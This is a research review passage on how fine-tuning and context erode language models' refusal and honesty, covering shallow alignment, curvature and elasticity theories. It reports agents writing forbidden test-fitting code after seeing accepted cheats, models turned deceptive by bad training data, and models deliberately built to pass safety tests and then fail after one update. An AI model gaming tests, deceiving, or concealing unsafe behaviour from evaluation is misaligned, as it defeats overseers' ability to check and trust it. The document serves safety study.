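Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Gentler settings, which partly protected refusal, may therefore help less here. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning gave some indication of how badly it would answer afterwards, though Zhang and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

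Most of this work scores answers for harmful content and does not compare them with the model's beliefs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers about code, mathematics or medicine, with separate sets of correct, subtly bad and severely bad answers for each subject. Training on the correct answers let them separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

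On the MASK questions that supply the fact, honesty was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics and 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the figures were 55.1% and 38.0%. On requests for disinformation, training on bad code lowered honesty from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on wrong mathematics did not lower it.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which counts a model as deceptive when its reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer does not. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%.

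| Subject of the training data | Correct answers | Subtly bad answers | Severely bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Every model trained on bad answers was more deceptive than the one trained on correct answers in the same subject, but most of the gaps are small. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Only the 12-point gap for severely bad medical advice is clearly larger than chance would explain.

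### How little bad data is enough?

In a more realistic experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into 10,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. With 1% bad answers, or about 100, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to a control trained on Alpaca alone. Llama's fell by only 8% relative to the original. General ability held up, and even with 5% bad answers, Llama's scores in mathematics and general knowledge were no lower than the control's.

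The 1% result comes from the MASK questions that supply the fact in the prompt, the ones with no test of belief. The results on DeceptionBench are weaker. Hu and colleagues say Qwen became more deceptive with 2% bad answers, but its rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%, less than one standard error. Llama's rate showed no consistent trend. It was 21.1% with 5% bad answers, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

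They also simulated an AI therapist that learned from its users' ratings. The deception rate was 27.9% when none of the simulated users held biased views and 30.5% when 10% did, a difference that is also well within chance. The rate reached 36.5% when all the users were biased, which is more suggestive but provides little evidence about the effect of a small biased minority.

### Changing what the model sees

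A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents (models that can use tools to carry out a task) programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by writing code to fit it.

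When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code. When the file contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a single sentence also increased cheating among lone agents. When they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

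Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the damage came from the first cheat, though not in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases that included an accepted cheat.

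The label explains part of the effect. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw. Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and that the cheat also shows agents a method that works.

These experiments measure rule-breaking, not lying. An agent that submits forbidden code may be passing it off as a real solution, but Vaid did not compare what agents said with what they believed. The tasks were also all programming problems with the same kind of fault. The results are strong evidence that context can overturn a trained behaviour, but only indirect evidence about honesty.

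### Giving way to an objection

A user who simply disagrees with a model applies much milder pressure. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5%. Simple objections produced the most corrections, while rebuttals that cited sources produced the most changes from right to wrong. Both percentages are shares of all cases, so they do not show how likely a model is to keep a right answer when challenged.

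A changed answer also doesn't prove dishonesty, because the model may have taken the objection as evidence, as a person unsure of their memory might. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left prompts that offer new evidence out of MASK. A tester could check whether a model was persuaded or only gave in by asking the question again in neutral wording, both in the same conversation and in a new one. A study that only marks answers right or wrong before and after the objection measures accuracy under pressure rather than honesty.

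### How does this compare with refusal?

Honesty has less room to collapse than refusal because its baseline is lower. Most safety-trained models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so a perturbation that breaks refusal is easy to see. Many of the models that Ren and colleagues tested already lied in more than 40% of MASK scenarios. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because MASK pressures models to lie, while a plain harmful request applies no pressure. A fairer comparison with MASK would test refusal using disguised or persuasive requests.

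Honesty and refusal differ most clearly in their response to ordinary training data, which damaged refusal but showed no sign of damaging honesty in these experiments. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-compliance rate by nearly 39 points, even with LoRA. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its deception rate barely changed, from 26.9% to 25.7%. Its honesty on the supplied-fact questions rose well above the original model's. However, the two teams may have trained the model differently, and a less obedient or more evasive model would also score as more honest.

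Bad training data harms both refusal and honesty. Ten harmful examples were enough to break refusal in Llama-2, whereas about 100 bad medical answers lowered honesty by 8% to 25%. These figures don't show that honesty is more robust, because Hu and colleagues mixed the medical answers with 10,000 ordinary examples.

It is also unclear whether honesty fails suddenly. Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights in steps and found that refusal failed abruptly past a threshold. A similar experiment that scored honesty with MASK at each step would show whether honesty does the same. In Hu and colleagues' data mixtures, honesty on MASK generally declined as the share of bad data grew, with no obvious threshold. Vaid's agents changed abruptly between zero cheats and one, but the number of cheats can't be varied more finely to test for a gradual change.

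Both kinds of failure can spread. Harmful fine-tuning examples weaken refusal of requests that were not in the training data, and emergent misalignment also affects answers to questions where there is nothing to refuse. In Vaid's experiments, the spread depended on whether the agent could still see the earlier conversation. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

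This suggests that a change of context is easier to undo than a change to the weights, if someone acts in time. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. In another test with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

There is less evidence about repairing honesty in the weights. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty of two Llama-2 models by about 9 to 12 points by instructing them to be truthful, and by about 7 to 13 points with training that adjusted their internal activity. Neither model had been damaged beforehand, so the study did not test whether honesty can be restored after a bad fine-tuning run.

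## Why does trained safety behaviour give way?

How easily a damaged behaviour can be repaired depends partly on whether the damage erased it or only stopped it from taking effect. Researchers disagree about which happens, and most of their evidence concerns refusal. There are four main explanations:

- safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply
- fine-tuning curves into a few sensitive directions in weight space
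- fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it
- models drift back towards their pre-training

More than one of these explanations may be true. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also lists explanations based on the training data, such as its similarity to the data used for safety training.

### Does safety training change only the first few words?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a particular harmful reply is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can make the whole reply very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. A shallowly trained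 model refuses because it nearly always starts with a refusal. If a reply starts some other way, the training has little effect on what follows.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, complied with 68.6% of the requests, but with only 2.1% when researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, people who open with a refusal seldom go on to help, and the base model had already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore appear to work by teaching the model only to open with a refusal.

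To find out whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared the trained model with the base model at each token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

Here P(w) is the trained model's probability for the next token w, Q(w) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose there were only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the trained model chose refusal 99% of the time and the base model 10%, D would be about 2.2. If the two models gave the same probabilities, D would be zero. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 42.1% of requests when its reply already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and with 57.0% when it began with the first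 40.

Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which soon almost all begin with refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this under stated assumptions, in which the training signal at later tokens starts weak, changes the model's predictions there very little, and so stays weak. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to another cause, which is that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive larger updates.

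Shallow training could also explain why fine-tuning does so much damage so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the probabilities of those tokens changed most.

Harmless data produced a similar pattern. Chat models learn to open helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets go straight to the point. This mismatch causes large gradients at the first tokens, which Qi and colleagues suspect also disturb the openings of refusals. When they trained Llama on dialogue summaries, compliance reached 22.1% after only ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did little harm,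 which also fits this explanation because those answers open the way the model's replies usually do.

A stronger test is to protect the first tokens and see whether the model still refuses. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to constrain changes strongly in the first five tokens of each answer and weakly in the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama complied with 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. A weak constraint on every token hardly helped (86.2%). A strong constraint on every token kept compliance at 0.5% but also blocked useful learning. A model trained that way on school mathematics solved 2.1% of problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

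Some of this protection came from warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps of the protected runs. Without warm-up, compliance after training on the harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. For the dialogue summaries, warm-up alone cut compliance from 23.4% to 3.8%, while protecting the first tokens without warm-up had almost no effect (23.1%). With that dataset, the size of the first few steps seems to have mattered more than protecting the first tokens.

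Deeper safety training solves only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. When a response already began with five harmful tokens, compliance fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. But after further training on the 100 harmful examples, the deepened model still complied with 55.2% of requests. Shallow safety training therefore explains much of the effect of a compliant opening but less of the effect of harmful fine-tuning. However, the researchers could only add this training to a finished model, and including it from the start might work better.

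More recent methods extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on a staged form of direct preference optimisation that suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, on average across three models. The models also resisted compliant openings better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This spread the changes from training across the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depended heavily on one early choice.

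### How could harmless training curve into danger?

Wei and colleagues' selected edits suggest that refusal depends on a sensitive subspace, a few directions in weight space along which a small move changes safety behaviour a lot. A random update would almost entirely miss such a subspace. With 100 sensitive directions among a billion weights, on average only one ten-millionth of the update's squared length would lie in them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on mathematics may become unsafe even if its gradient initially lies outside this subspace, because the gradient turns as the weights move.

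They find the sensitive directions with the Fisher matrix. This is a table with a row and a column for every weight, which records how strongly small changes to the weights, alone and in pairs, alter the probabilities of the model's replies. For a small move Δθ away from the trained weights,

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher matrix for safety-related requests. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the replies of the original and the changed model, not the harmful-compliance rate. Each of the matrix's main directions (its eigenvectors) has a curvature λ, and a move of length s along it causes a loss of ½λs². The sensitive subspace consists of the few directions with the largest curvature. Within it, doubling the distance moved quadruples the loss.

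The theory has three conditions. Most of the curvature must lie in a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient must start almost at right angles to them, and the gradient must turn towards them as training proceeds. An invented model with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a weight that doesn't affect safety and y a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy, where c is a constant. Training then moves the weights at the rates

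dx/dt = 1 + cy and dy/dt = cx

where t is the amount of training, or the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At first only x moves, and it grows to about t. But as x grows, y starts to move too, at a rate of about ct, so it reaches ct²/2. Putting this into ½λy² gives

safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the amount of training quadruples the drift into the sensitive direction and multiplies the safety loss by 16. A loss of 0.001 after 10 steps would become 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40. Someone who checked after 10 steps could easily conclude that the training was harmless. Cutting the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00002, with the same number of steps, would make the safety loss about 39 times smaller.

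Springer and colleagues derive a lower bound for a real model, under which the loss should grow at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. If the gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the beginning, the damage starts immediately. The drift then grows in proportion to t and the loss as t², so doubling the training multiplies the loss by only four.

### What did the curvature experiments find?

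Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. A judge model then scored the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average scores.

| Training data | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
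| Random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| School mathematics | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in all but two cases in Springer and colleagues' table, although they write that it always did. In both exceptions, Llama was trained with LoRA, once on dialogue summaries and once on mathematics, and its harmfulness score was 1.10, about the same as before training (1.11). Qwen was much more fragile, perhaps partly because they trained it at twice Llama's learning rate.

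They then tested whether geometry could explain these differences. Their overlap score measures how much of the weight change from a fine-tuning run lies along the directions with high safety curvature. To keep the computation manageable, they handled each weight matrix separately and compressed it to 4,096 dimensions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the ordinary ones. It didn't clearly flag the selected Alpaca examples, even though training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70.

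With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. This is a serious limitation, because much fine-tuning uses LoRA. Computing the score also requires the final change in weights, so it could help screen a model after training, but a customer could not use it beforehand to check whether a dataset is safe.

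None of these experiments tested the quartic law itself. Testing it requires measuring safety loss at several points during training, but Springer and colleagues compared only finished runs. They confirmed that the safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but did not calculate how strongly the gradient turns towards those directions because this would have taken too much computation.

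The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law therefore needs a further condition to keep this error small. Even then, it covers only early training, because the approximations fail once the weights have moved far.

The main version of the theory also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, which no real model is. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that the safety loss near the start is at least as large as the Fisher formula gives, apart from a small error. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their result supports this only for models and tasks that meet the theory's conditions, so it doesn't establish that every fine-tuning run weakens refusal.

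### Does safety have its own region of weight space?

If safety had its own directions in a model's weights, a developer could protect it by removing the part of each update that lies along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found no evidence of them. They took the main directions in which the weights had moved during alignment or safety training, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the update along those directions made the models better at mathematics or more harmful, depending on the data, than keeping an equal share along random directions.

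The differences were sometimes small. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the top three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random choices. In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the main directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and mathematical ability fell faster. This supports their conclusion that these directions matter for learning in general, not for safety in particular.

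This doesn't refute the curvature theory, which requires safety to be sensitive to changes along these directions but allows the directions to affect other behaviour too. The two groups also defined their directions differently, one by how the weights had moved and the other by how strongly the directions affect safe replies. But if ordinary learning relies on the same directions, a fine-tuning gradient is less likely to start at right angles to them. Damage would then begin at once, and curvature would be less necessary to explain it.

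### Is refusal erased or only disconnected?

Guo and colleagues propose that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representations of harmful content mostly intact but disrupts their effect on the output. In their account, the model forms these representations during pre-training, and safety training then links them to refusal. A small disturbance near the output can make the model answer a harmful request instead of refusing it.

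Researchers looked for a surviving refusal signal by converting the model's internal state at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the safety-trained model, refusal words had higher scores than compliance words by the final layers. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the refusal scores still rose through the network, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. This suggests that the refusal signal survived fine-tuning but was outweighed by a stronger compliance signal.

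They also copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal had held over compliance. Recovery at this layer should be nearly complete wherever the damage began, because the model does little after it except convert its state into token scores.

The evidence that refusal is recoverable is more direct. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General ability mostly held up, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on a reading test. Such quick recovery could mean that much of the original safety training survived, or that refusal is easy to learn. Giving the same ten examples to a model with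 no safety training would help distinguish these explanations.

Refusal also partly returned without any further training. When Guo and colleagues began each reply with an apology, compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. They infer that the fine-tuning had not erased the models' ability to refuse. But Qi and colleagues found that an apologetic opening also lowers compliance in base models, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that any safety training survived. The difference between the two copies is more suggestive, since the opening worked much better in the one with more safety training.

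*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides independent evidence that a model can represent harm internally without acting on it. The method inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then examines the model's internal state at those markers. As a harmful reply got longer, this state became easier to distinguish from the state during a harmless reply. The state at the reply's own words distinguished the two much less clearly. This finding concerns replies that have already become harmful, not models damaged by fine-tuning.

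Asif and Amiri found deeper damage in their stress test, which fine-tuned a model on ten harmful examples. They identified a group of directions in the model's internal activity that produce refusal, then tracked them during training. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less as training went on. When they identified the directions again in the fine-tuned model, the directions had shifted. They conclude that the structure behind refusal had moved, not just fallen out of use. Harmful examples may do this kind of damage while ordinary ones mostly disturb the output, but the two studies also used different training methods and measurements, which could also explain the difference.

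The routing account also depends on curvature, but it does not fit neatly with the quartic theory of Springer and colleagues, which requires steep curvature before fine-tuning begins. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made the safety curvature about 100 times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised it 11-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with a 1.2-fold rise for science questions. Much of the steepness therefore appeared after fine-tuning. Both groups did find that the curvature was concentrated in a few directions.

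The rise in curvature may be a symptom of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from the gradients of refusals, which shrink as a model becomes more certain to refuse and grow again as it becomes less certain. They tested whether curvature causes the loss by fine-tuning with ASAM, which steers training towards flatter regions. After 100 ordinary examples, the standard Qwen model's compliance was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it, while Llama's was 63.3% with ASAM and 75.4% without it. After 5,000 examples, Qwen complied slightly more often with ASAM (60.3%) than without it (57.9%). These results suggest that training towards flatter regions can delay the damage but doesn't prevent it.

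### Do models spring back to their pre-training?

Pre-training uses far more data than safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes models elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pre-trained behaviour. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so as a model loses a behaviour, it compresses examples of that behaviour less well.

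Their theorem covers a model trained on a large dataset, a much smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one that acts as the perturbation. As the perturbation grows, the model compresses both other datasets less well, at rates inversely related to their sizes:

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ constant × (N₁/N₂) × rate of loss on pre-training data

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the pre-training and alignment datasets. If N₁ is 10,000 times N₂, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data, ignoring the constant. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull acts on both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

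The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another, and their order may matter as well as their size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the assumed distribution against real data or tested elasticity across a model's whole training.

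They did test two of its consequences. The first is that training a model backward, towards its earlier behaviour, should be easier than training it forward. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the replies of later ones (forward) and later snapshots on the replies of earlier ones (backward). The training error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error also depends on how predictable the replies are, so the lower backward error could mean that earlier snapshots wrote more predictable text.

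The other, more surprising consequence is that a model with more safety training should revert faster, because it has moved further from its pre-trained state. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but got worse more quickly, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were nearing their pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that examples with large gradients may trigger this reversion most strongly, which would fit Guan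 and colleagues' results with outliers.

Experiments with ordinary data gave the opposite result. When Guo and colleagues changed all the weights, the Llama copy with more safety training held up better after 100 Alpaca examples. The same happened with Dolly, and in Qwen with both datasets. With Qwen and Dolly, the copy with about 10,000 extra safety examples complied with 67.8% of requests, compared with 79.6% for the copy with 256. More safety training therefore does not always make a model more fragile, though elasticity may still describe what happens when new data directly oppose the old, as in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

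Elasticity offers a simple reason why fine-tuning weakens refusal more than knowledge. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra training on science questions, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the loss of refusal. They take this to mean that refusal is unusually fragile. But the standard model had already scored 92.6% without the extra training, so most of the skill was in place beforehand. Elasticity predicts that skills acquired in pre-training will last.

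### Which predictions separate the explanations?

All four explanations predict that a short fine-tuning run can weaken refusal, so we cannot use further examples of this to choose between them. The table lists more distinctive predictions.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow training | Protecting the first few tokens prevents most of the damage | Confirmed in Llama-2 and Gemma, though warm-up accounts for part of the benefit in Llama-2 |
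| Curvature | Early safety loss grows at least as the fourth power of the amount of training | Not tested |
| Routing | The signs of harm survive inside the model, and a few examples restore refusal | Confirmed after ordinary fine-tuning, but ten harmful examples also shifted the internal structure |
| Elasticity | More safety training leads to a faster collapse | Confirmed with unsafe data, contradicted with ordinary data |

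The most useful next step is to measure when the damage occurs, because the explanations predict different timing. If large gradients at the first tokens cause the damage, most of it should come in the first few steps. Under the quartic law, damage should be small at first and then accelerate rapidly. Qi and colleagues' run on dialogue summaries, where most of the damage came within ten steps, looks more like the first pattern. But they reported compliance only after ten steps and at the end, so a brief acceleration within those ten steps would not have shown up.

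Their run on harmful examples has more measurements. Between the second and fourth steps, compliance went from 20.9 to 74.9 percentage points above its starting level, a 3.6-fold increase. This is far below the factor of 16 but close to the factor of four that Springer and colleagues derive for data that push directly into the sensitive subspace, as harmful examples probably do. The match may be a coincidence, because compliance cannot exceed 100% and isn't the loss that the theory describes. A proper test would use ordinary data and measure the KL divergence on safety requests after every step, at several learning rates.

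## Can tests of the finished model reveal hidden fragility?

Most explanations for the loss of refusal involve a model's weights, but developers usually judge a model by its answers. Bakman and colleagues proved that answers alone cannot reveal whether a small update will make a model unsafe, however many questions the tester asks. They also built language models that passed the usual safety tests, then failed them after one training step on harmless data. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces models this fragile.

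### Two theorems about testing by answers

A black-box test gives a model inputs and examines only its outputs. A model has static alignment if it passes Bakman and colleagues' static evaluation. It has post-update alignment if it still gives none of the forbidden answers after one gradient step on a chosen dataset. Testing after one step is a minimal requirement, since real fine-tuning usually takes many steps.

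Their first theorem shows that, for almost any list of forbidden answers and any update dataset, static alignment does not guarantee post-update alignment, and no black-box test can certify post-update alignment. This holds even if the tester sees the model's answer to every possible prompt, so the problem goes beyond the familiar complaint that safety tests cover too few prompts.

The second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model might start giving after one step has no upper limit, and can grow in proportion to the width of the network's hidden layer. In the formal version, the layer needs only slightly more units than there are answers to hide.

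Both theorems show that, for a well-behaved network of the kind they cover, there is another network that gives identical answers but fails after the update. They do not establish how often training produces such a network.

### Same answers, different weights

The proof relies on the fact that networks with different weights can compute the same function. The smallest example has two weights:

f = w₂w₁x

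Any pair of weights whose product is 1 gives f = x, so a tester who sees only outputs can't distinguish the pair (1, 1) from the pair (10, 0.1). But training changes each weight by an amount that depends on the other. Suppose that x is 1, and that the learning rate multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 0.1. If both weights change at once, the new values are

w₁′ = w₁ − 0.1w₂ and w₂′ = w₂ − 0.1w₁

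| | Balanced weights | Lopsided weights |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before the update | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ and w₂ after the update | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9.99 and −0.9 |
| Output after | 0.81 | −8.99 |

The same update changes one model slightly and reverses the other. It moves each model by exactly 10% of its norm, measured over both weights together, so a limit on total distance would treat the two changes as equal. Measuring each layer separately, as Peng and colleagues did, would reveal the difference, because the lopsided model's second weight changes by ten times its own size.

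Whoever chooses the weights can also choose the result. When the product of the weights is 1, the output after this update is 1.01 − 0.1(w₁² + w₂²), which can take any value up to 0.81 depending on how lopsided the weights are. The full proof replaces the two weights with matrices and inserts a third matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

A and A⁻¹ cancel when the network computes an answer, so every answer stays the same before the update, but they don't cancel in the gradients. Bakman and colleagues prove that with at least two hidden units, one can choose A to make the updated network give any desired output to a chosen question.

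The theorem requires the network to make some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero and nothing changes. The question with the forbidden answer must also be at least slightly related to the update. The proof treats a simplified network in which only the last two layers change, both are linear, and the output is a single number. A language model is more complicated, but parts of it have this structure. In LoRA, for instance, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged but alters the effect of the next gradient step.

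Bakman and colleagues' strict definition is very demanding because it covers every step size. In the example, replacing 0.1 with 3 makes the balanced model's output 4, so the model would fail if 4 were a forbidden answer, though nobody would train with such a large step. The theorem doesn't depend on extreme steps, because the proof gives a suitable A for whatever step size the user chooses.

The two-weight model also suggests why ordinary training might not produce such fragility. When steps are small, training changes w₁² and w₂² by almost the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. That difference is zero for the balanced weights and about 100 for the lopsided ones, so training that started from balanced weights would not reach the lopsided pair. Real networks have many more weights and are trained with other algorithms, so this is only weak evidence about them.

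### Language models built to fail

The theorems don't give a practical way to make a fragile language model, so Bakman and colleagues trained some. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they rewarded good behaviour at the current weights and bad behaviour after one training step on 32 ordinary Alpaca examples. They did this for refusal, honesty and privacy. They then compared the fragile models with the originals, before and after a real training step on the same examples or on other harmless data. The refusal tests used requests that were not in the fragile models' training, and a safety classifier judged the answers.

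The table gives results for a step size of 0.0001. AdvBench figures are the share of answers judged safe, and TriviaQA figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, AdvBench | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama, AdvBench | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
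| Original Mistral, AdvBench | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral, AdvBench | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
| Original Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Fragile Llama, TriviaQA | 54.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 54.9% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model gave safe answers on AdvBench nearly ten percentage points more often than the other Mistral model, so a developer choosing between them by that score would have picked the fragile one. The collapse was less complete on two other sets of requests. After the step on the original Alpaca examples, fragile Llama still gave safe answers to 54% of one set and 43% of the other, down from more than 90%.

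In the privacy test, the models were supposed to have forgotten facts about invented authors. Both fragile models revealed none of these facts before the update and all of them after it. Their knowledge of real authors and of the world stayed largely intact, so the update had not damaged the models in general. Llama's score on world facts, for example, fell from 93.3% to 92.7%.

The honesty result is harder to interpret because it is based only on trivia scores. Bakman and colleagues had trained the model to give deliberately false answers after the update, so lying is a more likely explanation than lost knowledge.

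### How far does the effect extend?

The fragility depended on the size of the update step. Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would fail after a step of 0.00001, but the resulting models behaved poorly before the step and did not collapse after it. The Llama version gave safe answers to 54% of AdvBench requests before the step and 53% after it, so it would have failed an ordinary static test.

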